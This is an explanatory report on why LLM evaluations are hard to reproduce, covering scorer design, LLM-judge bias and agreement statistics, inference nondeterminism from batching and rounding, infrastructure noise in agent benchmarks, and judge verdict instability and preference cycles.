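# Evaluator bias, prompt sensitivity and model drift as obstacles to reproducible LLM evaluation

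## How does an evaluation turn a model's answers into a score?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. To evaluate one, people send it a set of questions or tasks, mark its answers and report a total score. Developers use these scores to compare versions, companies use them to choose products, and public bodies use them to gauge what a model could do if misused. An evaluation is reproducible if other people can follow its description and get about the same score. LLM evaluations often aren't reproducible. According to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 call for comments on a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, consistent practices for such evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

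Most evaluations use a benchmark, a published set of test items with a rule for marking them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent a wider phenomenon. For example, in GSM8K the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The score is mainly of interest as evidence of that reasoning, which it provides only if the problems test the reasoning and the metric marks the answers correctly.

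### One item, from question to total

A harness is the software that sends the prompts, collects the answers, applies the marking rule and adds up the marks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a harness called Inspect. UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* contains a simple example, the question "What is the capital of France?" with the target answer "Paris".

Before any model is involved, someone chooses the questions. This item is one of thousands that could test geography, and a different selection would give a different total. Someone then writes the test prompt, which is the exact wording and layout of the question as the model receives it. The prompt may include four lettered options or an instruction to answer in one word. Layout alone can change the score a great deal. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues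 (2024) found that the open model Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% on a set of science questions in one common prompt style and 81.3% in another.

The evaluator sends the prompt to the system under test, the model or product whose answers will be graded. A name alone doesn't fully identify that system, because a provider may update a hosted model, and two providers may serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from a group of governments, therefore asks evaluators to record the provider as well as the model.

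Sampling settings come next. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns those scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here the sum runs over all tokens j, and T is the temperature. Suppose that at T = 1 an answer can open with only two tokens, "Paris" with probability 0.8 and "The" with probability 0.2. The probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of "Paris" approaches 1. Two other settings limit which tokens can be drawn. The top_k setting keeps the k most probable tokens, and top_p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a different first token can lead to a different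 answer. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, for reasons such as the way a provider batches requests. Models that reason at length before answering also have an effort setting, and more effort generally raises the score.

The scorer turns the model's answer into a mark. In the Inspect example, it checks whether the answer ends with the target. If the target is "Paris", then "The capital of France is Paris" passes, but "Paris, on the Seine" fails even though it is equally right. A looser rule that accepts the target anywhere in the text would pass both answers, but it would also pass the wrong answer "Not Paris but Lyon".

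Often a parser must first find the answer in the model's output. One of UK AISI's example scorers takes the last number in the output and compares it with the target, so it would read "The total is 42 (see step 3)" as 3. When the parser finds nothing usable, the item's score depends on a fallback rule. Under UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, an answer that lacks the required pattern counts as incorrect, but an unreadable verdict from a grading model leaves the item out of the total. For example, if a grading model passes 80 items out of 100, fails 10 and returns 10 unreadable verdicts, the score is 88.9% if the unreadable ones are left out and 80% if they count as failures.

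In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy changed by as much as 0.317 between the first round and the last. But their software had recorded every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A, and had saved neither the raw responses nor a record of which ones were unreadable. They concluded that they could not attribute the gain to the debate.

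The last step is to combine the scores on individual questions into a total. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over questions and averaging over subjects give results that differ by several percentage points. If the harness asks each question several times, someone must also decide how to combine the attempts. A system that answers a question correctly half the time scores 0.50 on it by the mean, and 0.94 under pass@4, which gives credit if any of four attempts succeeds. Small choices like these add up. Three independent implementations of MMLU produced widely different scores for the same models and ranked them in different orders.

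### Three kinds of scorer

The problem with "Paris, on the Seine" is general, because the same idea can be worded in many ways and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings mean the same thing are the models being evaluated. Biderman and colleagues, who maintain a widely used harness of their own, named this the Key Problem and describe three kinds of response. Evaluators can restrict the answers until a mechanical check suffices, using multiple-choice options, string matching or, for code, a unit test. They can pay people to read the answers, which is slow and expensive and introduces human error. Or they can have a model grade the answers.

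Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, 17.1% used LLM graders and 13.0% used human ratings. Their sample stops at 2024, so the share using LLM graders is probably higher now.

Essays, advice and conversation have no fixed string to match. Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text, which helps little when a good answer may share almost none. Evaluators therefore use a judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. In the Paris example, the judge prompt from UK AISI includes the criterion "The answer should name Paris as the capital of France", and the judge can accept any phrasing that meets it. But the judge adds a second pipeline with its own prompt, version, temperature and parser, and a change in any of them can move the score even if the answers stay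 the same.

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging as a function R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the C's are the candidate answers and R is the result. With n = 1 the judging is pointwise, and the judge scores one answer on a scale. With n = 2 it is pairwise, and the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. Pairwise judging picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 15 pairs for 6 systems to 1,225 for 50. Pointwise judging scales easily, but absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences when the judge changes, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, the paper that established LLM judging.

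"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" introduced two tests of human preference because MMLU scores didn't capture it well. People much preferred talking to the chatbot Vicuna-13B over LLaMA-13B, the base model it was built from, but the gap between their MMLU scores was modest, at 52.1 to 47.0. MT-Bench consists of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, coding and roleplay. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. On MT-Bench, with OpenAI's GPT-4 as the pointwise judge, Vicuna scored 6.39 out of 10 and LLaMA 2.61.

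To check the judge, they collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six models. GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The often-repeated claim that judges reach over 80% agreement with people comes from this result. The 85% figure leaves out ties and counts GPT-4 as undecided whenever swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict, so it rests on 859 of 1,343 votes. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. By June 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed GPT-4's marks next to the results of 42,000 human votes, and the practice spread from there. Newer models have long since replaced both that GPT-4 and the six systems it graded, so the 80%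 figure does not show how well a current judge performs on a different task.

### Random error and bias

In this report, repeatability means getting the same result when the same set-up is run again. Reproducibility means getting the same result when another team, or the same team at a later date, runs the evaluation as described. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, and validity is whether it measures what its users intend it to measure.

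Suppose that people would accept 70% of a system's answers. One judge grades those answers five times and returns 66, 74, 69, 71 and 70. The results scatter around a mean of 70, and the scatter is random error. A different judge returns 78, 77, 78, 79 and 78. It is the more reliable of the two and the less valid, because its mean is 8 points too high every time, and an error that keeps its direction is a bias. Averaging n independent runs leaves an expected squared error of

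bias² + s²/n

where s² is the variance between runs. After five runs that comes to 1.7 for the scattered judge and 64.1 for the steady one. After a hundred runs it is 0.1 and 64.0. Repetition cures the first judge and does nothing for the second.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, describe the extreme case of a judge that always picks the first answer, which would be perfectly repeatable but uninformative. They also found two real judges with near-perfect repeatability and a marked position bias. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, add that consistency is only half of validity. A verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and it should change when a small edit does. Judges that scored at least 0.90 on the test of staying the same averaged 0.945 on it, but 0.319 on the test of changing.

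A bias that is the same for every system doesn't change the ranking, but one that differs between systems can. If a judge adds 8 points to one system's score and 2 to its rival's, the gap between them is wrong by 6. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) isolates this system-by-judge error with generalizability theory, a statistical framework that divides the variation in scores among its sources. It shows that only adding judges, not test items, reduces the error. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), which used five judges on MT-Bench, consistent differences in the judges' leniency accounted for more than 94% of the variance in the benchmark score at the default setting.

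According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over items, prompt variants and repeated runs shrinks the error that each contributes, but the effect of a fixed choice, such as one model, one temperature or one scoring method, remains until the evaluator tries others. Close agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model is therefore evidence about only that prompt and that model, as *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains for the grading of language learners. Many benchmark papers do not quantify even the random error, since Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of them.

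### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators usually check a judge by counting how often it agrees with people. Raw agreement flatters a judge when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two raters who both nearly always choose A will agree often without reading anything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Observed agreement is pₒ. Chance agreement, pₑ, is the agreement two raters would reach if each kept their own proportions of A and B but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

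If a judge and a person agree on 85% of pairs and each chooses A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If both choose A 90% of the time and still agree on 85% of pairs, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17. Out of 1,000 pairs in this second case, the two agree on A in 825, agree on B in 25 and differ on 150. Kappa is low because the judge matches only 25 of the person's 100 B choices.

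The same pattern appears in real data. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tested judges on software tasks, found that they agreed with one another 79.1% of the time when they were given the correct answer and 92.6% when they were not. Kappa was much lower than raw agreement in both conditions, at 0.419 with the answer and 0.559 without it, values usually labelled moderate. The higher raw agreement without the answer came largely from a prompt that narrowed the verdicts to fewer categories.

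Norman and colleagues report a gap of about the same size for 21 judges on MT-Bench, with raw agreement of about 85% and a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to kappa's correction for chance, but that can hardly explain all of it. Chance agreement would have to be 0.71 to turn 0.85 into 0.48, and it would be far lower if the labels are balanced, as they say. Their raw figure excludes the pairs that people called ties. If their kappa includes those pairs, the two numbers describe different sets of data, and much of the gap is the earlier MT-Bench difference between 85% agreement without ties and 66% with them.

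Kappa also doesn't show why two raters agree. Chen and colleagues found that simple predictors using only surface features of the answers reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. A judge could get a respectable kappa on these votes partly by rewarding the same features.

### Three obstacles together

Evaluator bias is systematic error in a judge's scoring of the quality it should measure. Prompt sensitivity is how much a score changes when someone rewords a test prompt or judge prompt without changing the task. Model drift is change over time in the system under test, or in the judge, while its name stays the same. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam et al., 2026) models an observed difference as the sum of a true difference, a systematic effect of the method and random error. This is a useful first approximation, but method effects may not simply add.

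A support chatbot could score 71 in March and 77 in September even though the quality of its help has not changed. In this example, the team reworded the test prompt between the two tests, which made the answers longer, and the judge's provider replaced the model without changing its name. The old judge rewarded length and would have given the September answers 76. The new judge rewards length less but marks more generously, so it would have given the March answers 75. The rewording therefore adds 5 points under the old judge but only 2 under the new one, so the team cannot measure its effect once and subtract it from every later score. If the team kept the March answers, it can grade them again with the September judge and trace 4 of the 6 points to the change of judge. If it kept only the total scores, it cannot do this, and the rise will look like an improvement in the chatbot.

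## Why do two identical runs give different results?

On an ordinary server, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, yet many evaluators expect identical text and run each test once. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

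### Rounding, batches and other people's traffic

A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits and has to round after most additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a format that keeps three digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 gives 1253.4, which the format stores as 1250. Adding another 23.4 gives 1273.4, which it stores as 1270. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and adding 1230 to that gives 1276.8, which it stores as 1280.

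An LLM adds up long lists of numbers for every token it writes, and changing the order of addition can change its output. The usual explanation for why the order differs between identical runs is concurrency. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a sum among many cores, and if it adds the cores' results as they arrive, the order depends on which core finishes first. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains the variation this way.

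Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation because the software that runs LLMs almost never adds numbers in the order they arrive. It either assigns a whole sum to one core or splits the sum into parts and combines them in a fixed order. The company multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got results that matched to the last bit, although a race between cores should have produced differences.

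The size of the batch can change between two identical runs. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software divides the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's sum from start to finish. In a small batch that would leave most cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. This is faster, but it changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would return the same answers. A user can't arrange that, because the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

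Kernel choice and caching can also make identical runs differ. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that a server has several kernels (small GPU programs) for the same calculation and chooses among them according to the batch. Two kernels can round the same sum differently. The grouping of the additions also depends on how much of the prompt is still in the server's cache from earlier requests. The variation disappears when no other requests share the batch. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small model handling one request at a time, on one GPU and in one number format, repeated its output exactly.

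### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding errors don't change which token the model picks. If the best token has a probability of 90% and the next has 5%, a slight error won't swap them. But it can when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The model therefore wrote "know" the first time and "have" the second, and every later token followed from different text. Reasoning models are especially vulnerable because they write thousands of tokens before answering, and their top two candidates are often close together.

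The number format also affects how much results vary. BF16, a common format for running LLMs, uses 7 bits for a number's digits, FP16 uses 10 and FP32 uses 23. Yuan and colleagues ran four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. On one benchmark, AIME 2024, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across the set-ups for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not reason at length, it was 1.71 points in BF16.

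The 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three problems, because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points, even though almost every answer differed somewhere in its wording between set-ups.

The size of the benchmark explains much of this. If a system passes item i with probability p(i), and the items vary independently, the standard deviation of the total score between runs is

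√( Σ p(i) × (1 − p(i)) ) / N

where N is the number of items. An item that the system always passes or always fails adds nothing. Suppose that a fifth of the items are coin flips and the rest are certain. The standard deviation is then 4.1 points on a benchmark of 30 items and 1.0 point on one of 500.

The 12 set-ups differed in hardware as well as batch size, so they tested reproducibility more than repeatability. Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of traffic by giving the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K to one server at temperature zero, first 8 at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. With Llama-3.1-70B, the counts were 484 and 16. Accuracy was 93.7%, 93.9% and 94.0% for Qwen and between 94.6% and 94.9% for Llama. It hardly changed because gains on some problems offset losses on others. This noise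 therefore barely affects the total score on a large benchmark of short answers, but it matters more when comparing two runs item by item, because server load will cause a few of the apparent improvements and regressions.

### What repeatable output costs

The direct remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which *CoRun* (2026) defines as one that gives a request the same output regardless of the batch's size, the other requests in it and the request's position among them. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels by making them add numbers in the same order at every batch size. The hardest case was attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier ones. Standard attention software splits a long sum into however many pieces will keep the cores busy. The new kernel fixes the size of the pieces, so a sum over 1,000 entries always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels,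 all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

They also took longer to generate. A batch of 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds on the standard server, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after improvements to attention. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source servers, have since added deterministic modes based on the same principle. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needs determinism forces its whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in one test. Xin and colleagues found that the two servers' deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings, although the largest slowdowns came from overloaded runs whose queues kept growing.

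Repeatable output slows models down less than it used to, so speed is no longer much of a reason for people who run their own models to do without it. Xin and colleagues' own system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and holds constant only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is chosen. This adds 4% to 17% to the standard time per token. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch, with an overhead of 5.4% to 6.9%.

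However, Detent's output repeats only for one model on one deployment with one set of fixed values, so a team with different GPUs may still get different text. FP32 gives more consistent results across hardware, but it roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast method stores the model's weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which takes 34% less memory than full FP32.

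Repeatable output does not make a score more accurate. Detent scored 93.48% on GSM8K with one set of fixed values and 94.16% with another, using the same Qwen model. Determinism is useful for debugging, auditing and checking that a code change affected nothing else. An evaluator still needs several runs to estimate how good a system is.

Repeated runs are also the only option for most users of hosted models, since the provider chooses which kernels its servers use. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a temperature above zero, running the evaluation several times and reporting the mean with error bars. When they averaged 64 runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME instead of 16, the standard deviation between set-ups in BF16 fell from 1.72 points to 0.37. The same noise can flip a hosted judge's verdict on an unchanged answer, and it makes a real change in a hosted model harder to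 detect.

### Agents magnify small differences

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line. Each step depends on the results of earlier ones, so a single changed token early on can lead the agent to open a different file, get a different error message and try a different solution.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary as a result. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults with unit tests that check the repairs. They ran it ten times for each combination of three open models, two temperature settings and two scaffolds (the software that gives the model its tools). For each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Runs usually diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens.

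Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread for any of the combinations, and it widened some. It also lowered the share of tasks DeepSWE-preview solved with the same scaffold, from 31.4% at temperature 1.0 to 20.4%. An evaluator who chose zero for repeatability would have badly underrated the model and still not have got a repeatable score. With the other scaffold and a temperature of 1.0, the same model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times.

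If one run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these results, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A new method that beats an old one by 2 or 3 points, with one run of each, may therefore be no better. Results on individual tasks are even less stable. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other when identical first attempts were made at temperature zero.

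### When the environment is part of the test

Some of the variation in agent scores comes from the computing resources available to the agent, not from the model's text. An agent installs packages, compiles programs and runs tests inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of memory and processing power. If the container runs out of memory, the agent fails.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) began with such a discrepancy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Container software has separate settings for the amount of memory it reserves and the limit at which it kills the container.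 Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so even a momentary spike in memory use could end a run, whereas the leaderboard's host tolerated brief overruns.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures (1x) to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at 1x to 2.1% at 3x and 0.5% without a cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than at 1x (p < 0.01).

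Between 1x and 3x, errors fell sharply but the change in success rate was within the noise (p = 0.40), because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between 3x and no cap, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the extra memory was now making the tasks easier. In one task that involves fitting a Bayesian network, for example, some models start by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with generous memory, but with tight memory the container crashes before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and succeed either way.

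Anthropic therefore recommends that benchmarks specify both settings for each task, with enough room between them to absorb spikes but not enough to change the score. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended figure. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. The 3x limit is a reasonable compromise, but a p-value of 0.40 doesn't establish that it has no effect. Scores still varied by almost 2 points across the moderate range of settings, which is as large as many leaderboard leads.

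The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems, Anthropic found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, considers the environment a moderate influence compared with the scaffold. Changing the scaffold alone shifted GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points. Epoch AI's assessment fits Anthropic's SWE-bench result, but Terminal-Bench is more demanding.

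Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Web Services found larger effects on Terminal-Bench when they removed the time limits as well as the memory limits. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, they ran 13 closed models, whose weights are not public, five times each with and without these limits. The table shows the percentage of tasks that five of the models solved. All five models now have successors.

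| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6 | 66.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 1.8 |

Because the gains are uneven, the limits affect comparisons between models as well as their scores. GPT-5.3 leads Opus 4.6 by about 1 point with limits and trails it by about 2 without them. Both gaps are well within the margins of error, which are roughly 4 points on each score. GPT-5.2 trails Gemini 3 Flash slightly with limits and leads it by 8 points without them.

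Time limits account for much of this variation. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the benchmark, had run out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's own. Most of that gap closed when they allowed up to 32 times as long, so it mainly reflected a difference in speed rather than ability.

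Speed depends partly on the servers. Gupta and colleagues found that slow responses and retries from the model's provider used up the time meant for solving the task, and that several tasks on one machine had to share its network connection while downloading packages. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its API, but has not measured this formally. When Epoch AI tested open models through several hosting companies, some companies refused requests for exceeding a rate limit, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Epoch AI counted these as failures in that test, which lowered the models' scores for problems the hosting companies had caused.

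Evaluators count such errors differently. Gupta and colleagues treat every crash as a failure. For its public results, Epoch AI normally reruns the affected items until the errors are gone. Dropping crashed runs from the total is the worst choice for a benchmark like Terminal-Bench. Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, so leaving them out would inflate the score.

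Even a carefully specified environment changes over time. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks, and 12 of those tasks had broken after release because a package, website or public API they relied on had changed. Together, the repairs to the defective tasks changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points.

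## How stable is a judge's verdict, and do more votes help?

A judge can reverse its verdict on two answers that haven't changed. Sampling causes some of these reversals, and rounding and batching cause others even at temperature zero. The flip rate measures how often this happens on one item:

flip rate = 1 − (votes for the most common verdict) / (all votes)

If a judge compares the same two answers 50 times and votes for A 40 times, for B 8 times and for a tie twice, the flip rate is 20%.

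### Fifty votes on each pair

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured flip rates on 29 questions in ten categories. Each question had one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, and Yagubyan chose pairs in which both were good. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at temperature 1.0. They also scored each answer separately 50 times on a ten-point scale.

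The mean flip rate was 13.6%, but few questions were close to that average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and about three in ten questions never flipped. Another 28% had a flip rate above 20%, and the highest was 56%, on a reasoning question where GPT-4.1-mini split its votes among A, B and a tie. Coding, writing and reasoning questions flipped most, while knowledge and role-play questions stayed below 5%. Setting the temperature to zero cut the mean to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though one question still flipped half the time.

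Yagubyan then drew random samples from the 50 votes and checked how often the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single vote matched 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took three votes, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 questions with flip rates of 10% or more, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 votes did not reach 95%.

These figures show how many votes it takes to find the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. On the closest pairs, that verdict is hardly worth finding. If a judge picks one answer 52% of the time and the other 48%, identifying the majority with 95% probability takes about 1,700 votes. Recording a tie takes fewer votes and is more informative.

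Yagubyan warns that a 100-question benchmark with one vote per question would contain about 14 wrong outcomes. Many of these errors would cancel out in the total score. If every verdict counts as a win or a loss, GPT-4o-mini's flip rates would give the win rate on 100 such questions a standard deviation of about 3 points between runs.

The study is small, with only 29 questions and two inexpensive judges from one provider, both since replaced. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, was judging its own answers. The study deliberately uses pairs of answers close in quality, so flip rates should be lower where one answer is clearly better. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers, so position bias may account for some of the flips.

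In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran a larger test at temperature zero, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models as judges. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, repeating each comparison ten times. Ayyagari reports the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is higher than the flip rate for the same votes. If ten votes split 7 to 3, the flip rate is 30%, but 21 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, or 47%.

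By this measure, the judges' self-disagreement ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. On the 500 prompts of the Arena-Hard benchmark, it was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's verdict changed between runs on only about one comparison in eight, but on those comparisons, 40% of run pairs disagreed.

Haiku's disagreement rate was probably so low partly because the comparisons were easy. The reference answers came from an early version of GPT-4, which most of the ten models should beat. In a pilot that compared two Gemini 2.5 models directly, Haiku's disagreement rate was 2.9%, although the pilot also asked for verdicts in a different format.

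The noise in Gemini's verdicts mostly averaged out in the ranking, and its top one, three and five models were the same in all ten runs. The two Sonnet judges were less stable, and their top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs. Most of the uncertainty about neighbouring ranks still came from the limited number of prompts, not from the judge. An evaluator with money for more judging should therefore usually add new prompts before adding votes on old ones.

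*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, provides similar evidence. It used GPT-4o mini to grade 200 items per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small compared with the full range of scores, but about as large as the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

### Decisive verdicts, nearly equal scores

Yagubyan's judges often picked a clear winner while giving the two answers almost the same score. The two answers' mean scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can turn a weak or non-existent difference into a verdict.

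Some of the small differences in score between the GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o answers are probably real, and pairwise judging may be detecting them. The significance test could have missed them because it compared all the answers from one model with all the answers from the other, so a question on which one model did better could cancel a question on which the other did. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, which gives the difference between two means of 50 scores a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is three times that standard error.

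A lopsided vote doesn't show that one answer is much better than the other. A judge could prefer the same answer 49 times out of 50 because of a trivial advantage that it consistently detects. Single scores are noisy, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points each, so a 9 against an 8 is weak evidence of any difference in quality.

Stronger judges also give scores that conflict with their pairwise verdicts. Feng, Wang and colleagues tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, 2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores matched its pairwise verdicts 68.5% of the time when six models of varied ability had written the answers, but 32.5% when one model had written all six. Tied scores probably explain part of the drop, since a judge will often give similar answers the same score even if it prefers one in a direct comparison.

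### Preference cycles

A judge's verdicts can also be inconsistent across pairs. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking fits all three verdicts. If each verdict were a coin flip, the three would form such a cycle a quarter of the time. Cycles can also occur when the judge's criteria change between comparisons, for example if accuracy decides one and brevity the next.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for cycles in judges' verdicts on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. For each of 30 documents, four judges compared every pair of summaries from eight systems on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The judges were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-Small-3.1, all of which now have successors.

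Depending on the judge and criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of the possible triples were cycles, yet 33% to 67% of documents had at least one. The second range is higher mostly because each document's eight summaries form 56 triples. If each triple had an independent 2% chance of being a cycle, 68% of documents would contain one. The actual cycles were somewhat more concentrated than independence would imply. On one document, 17 of Mistral-Small's 56 triples were cycles, slightly more than the 14 that coin flips would produce on average.

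Gupta and Kumar also tried reversing the fewest verdicts that would remove the cycles. This didn't consistently bring the rankings closer to human rankings, so cycles are more useful for finding documents that need a human reader than for correcting a ranking. Some cycles may come from position bias, because the judges saw each pair three times, and an odd number of trials can't be split evenly between the two presentation orders.

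Cycles are more common when the answers are similar in quality. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the three models it compared differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, produced cycles on 21% to 23% of instructions whichever models it compared, close to the rate expected from coin flips.

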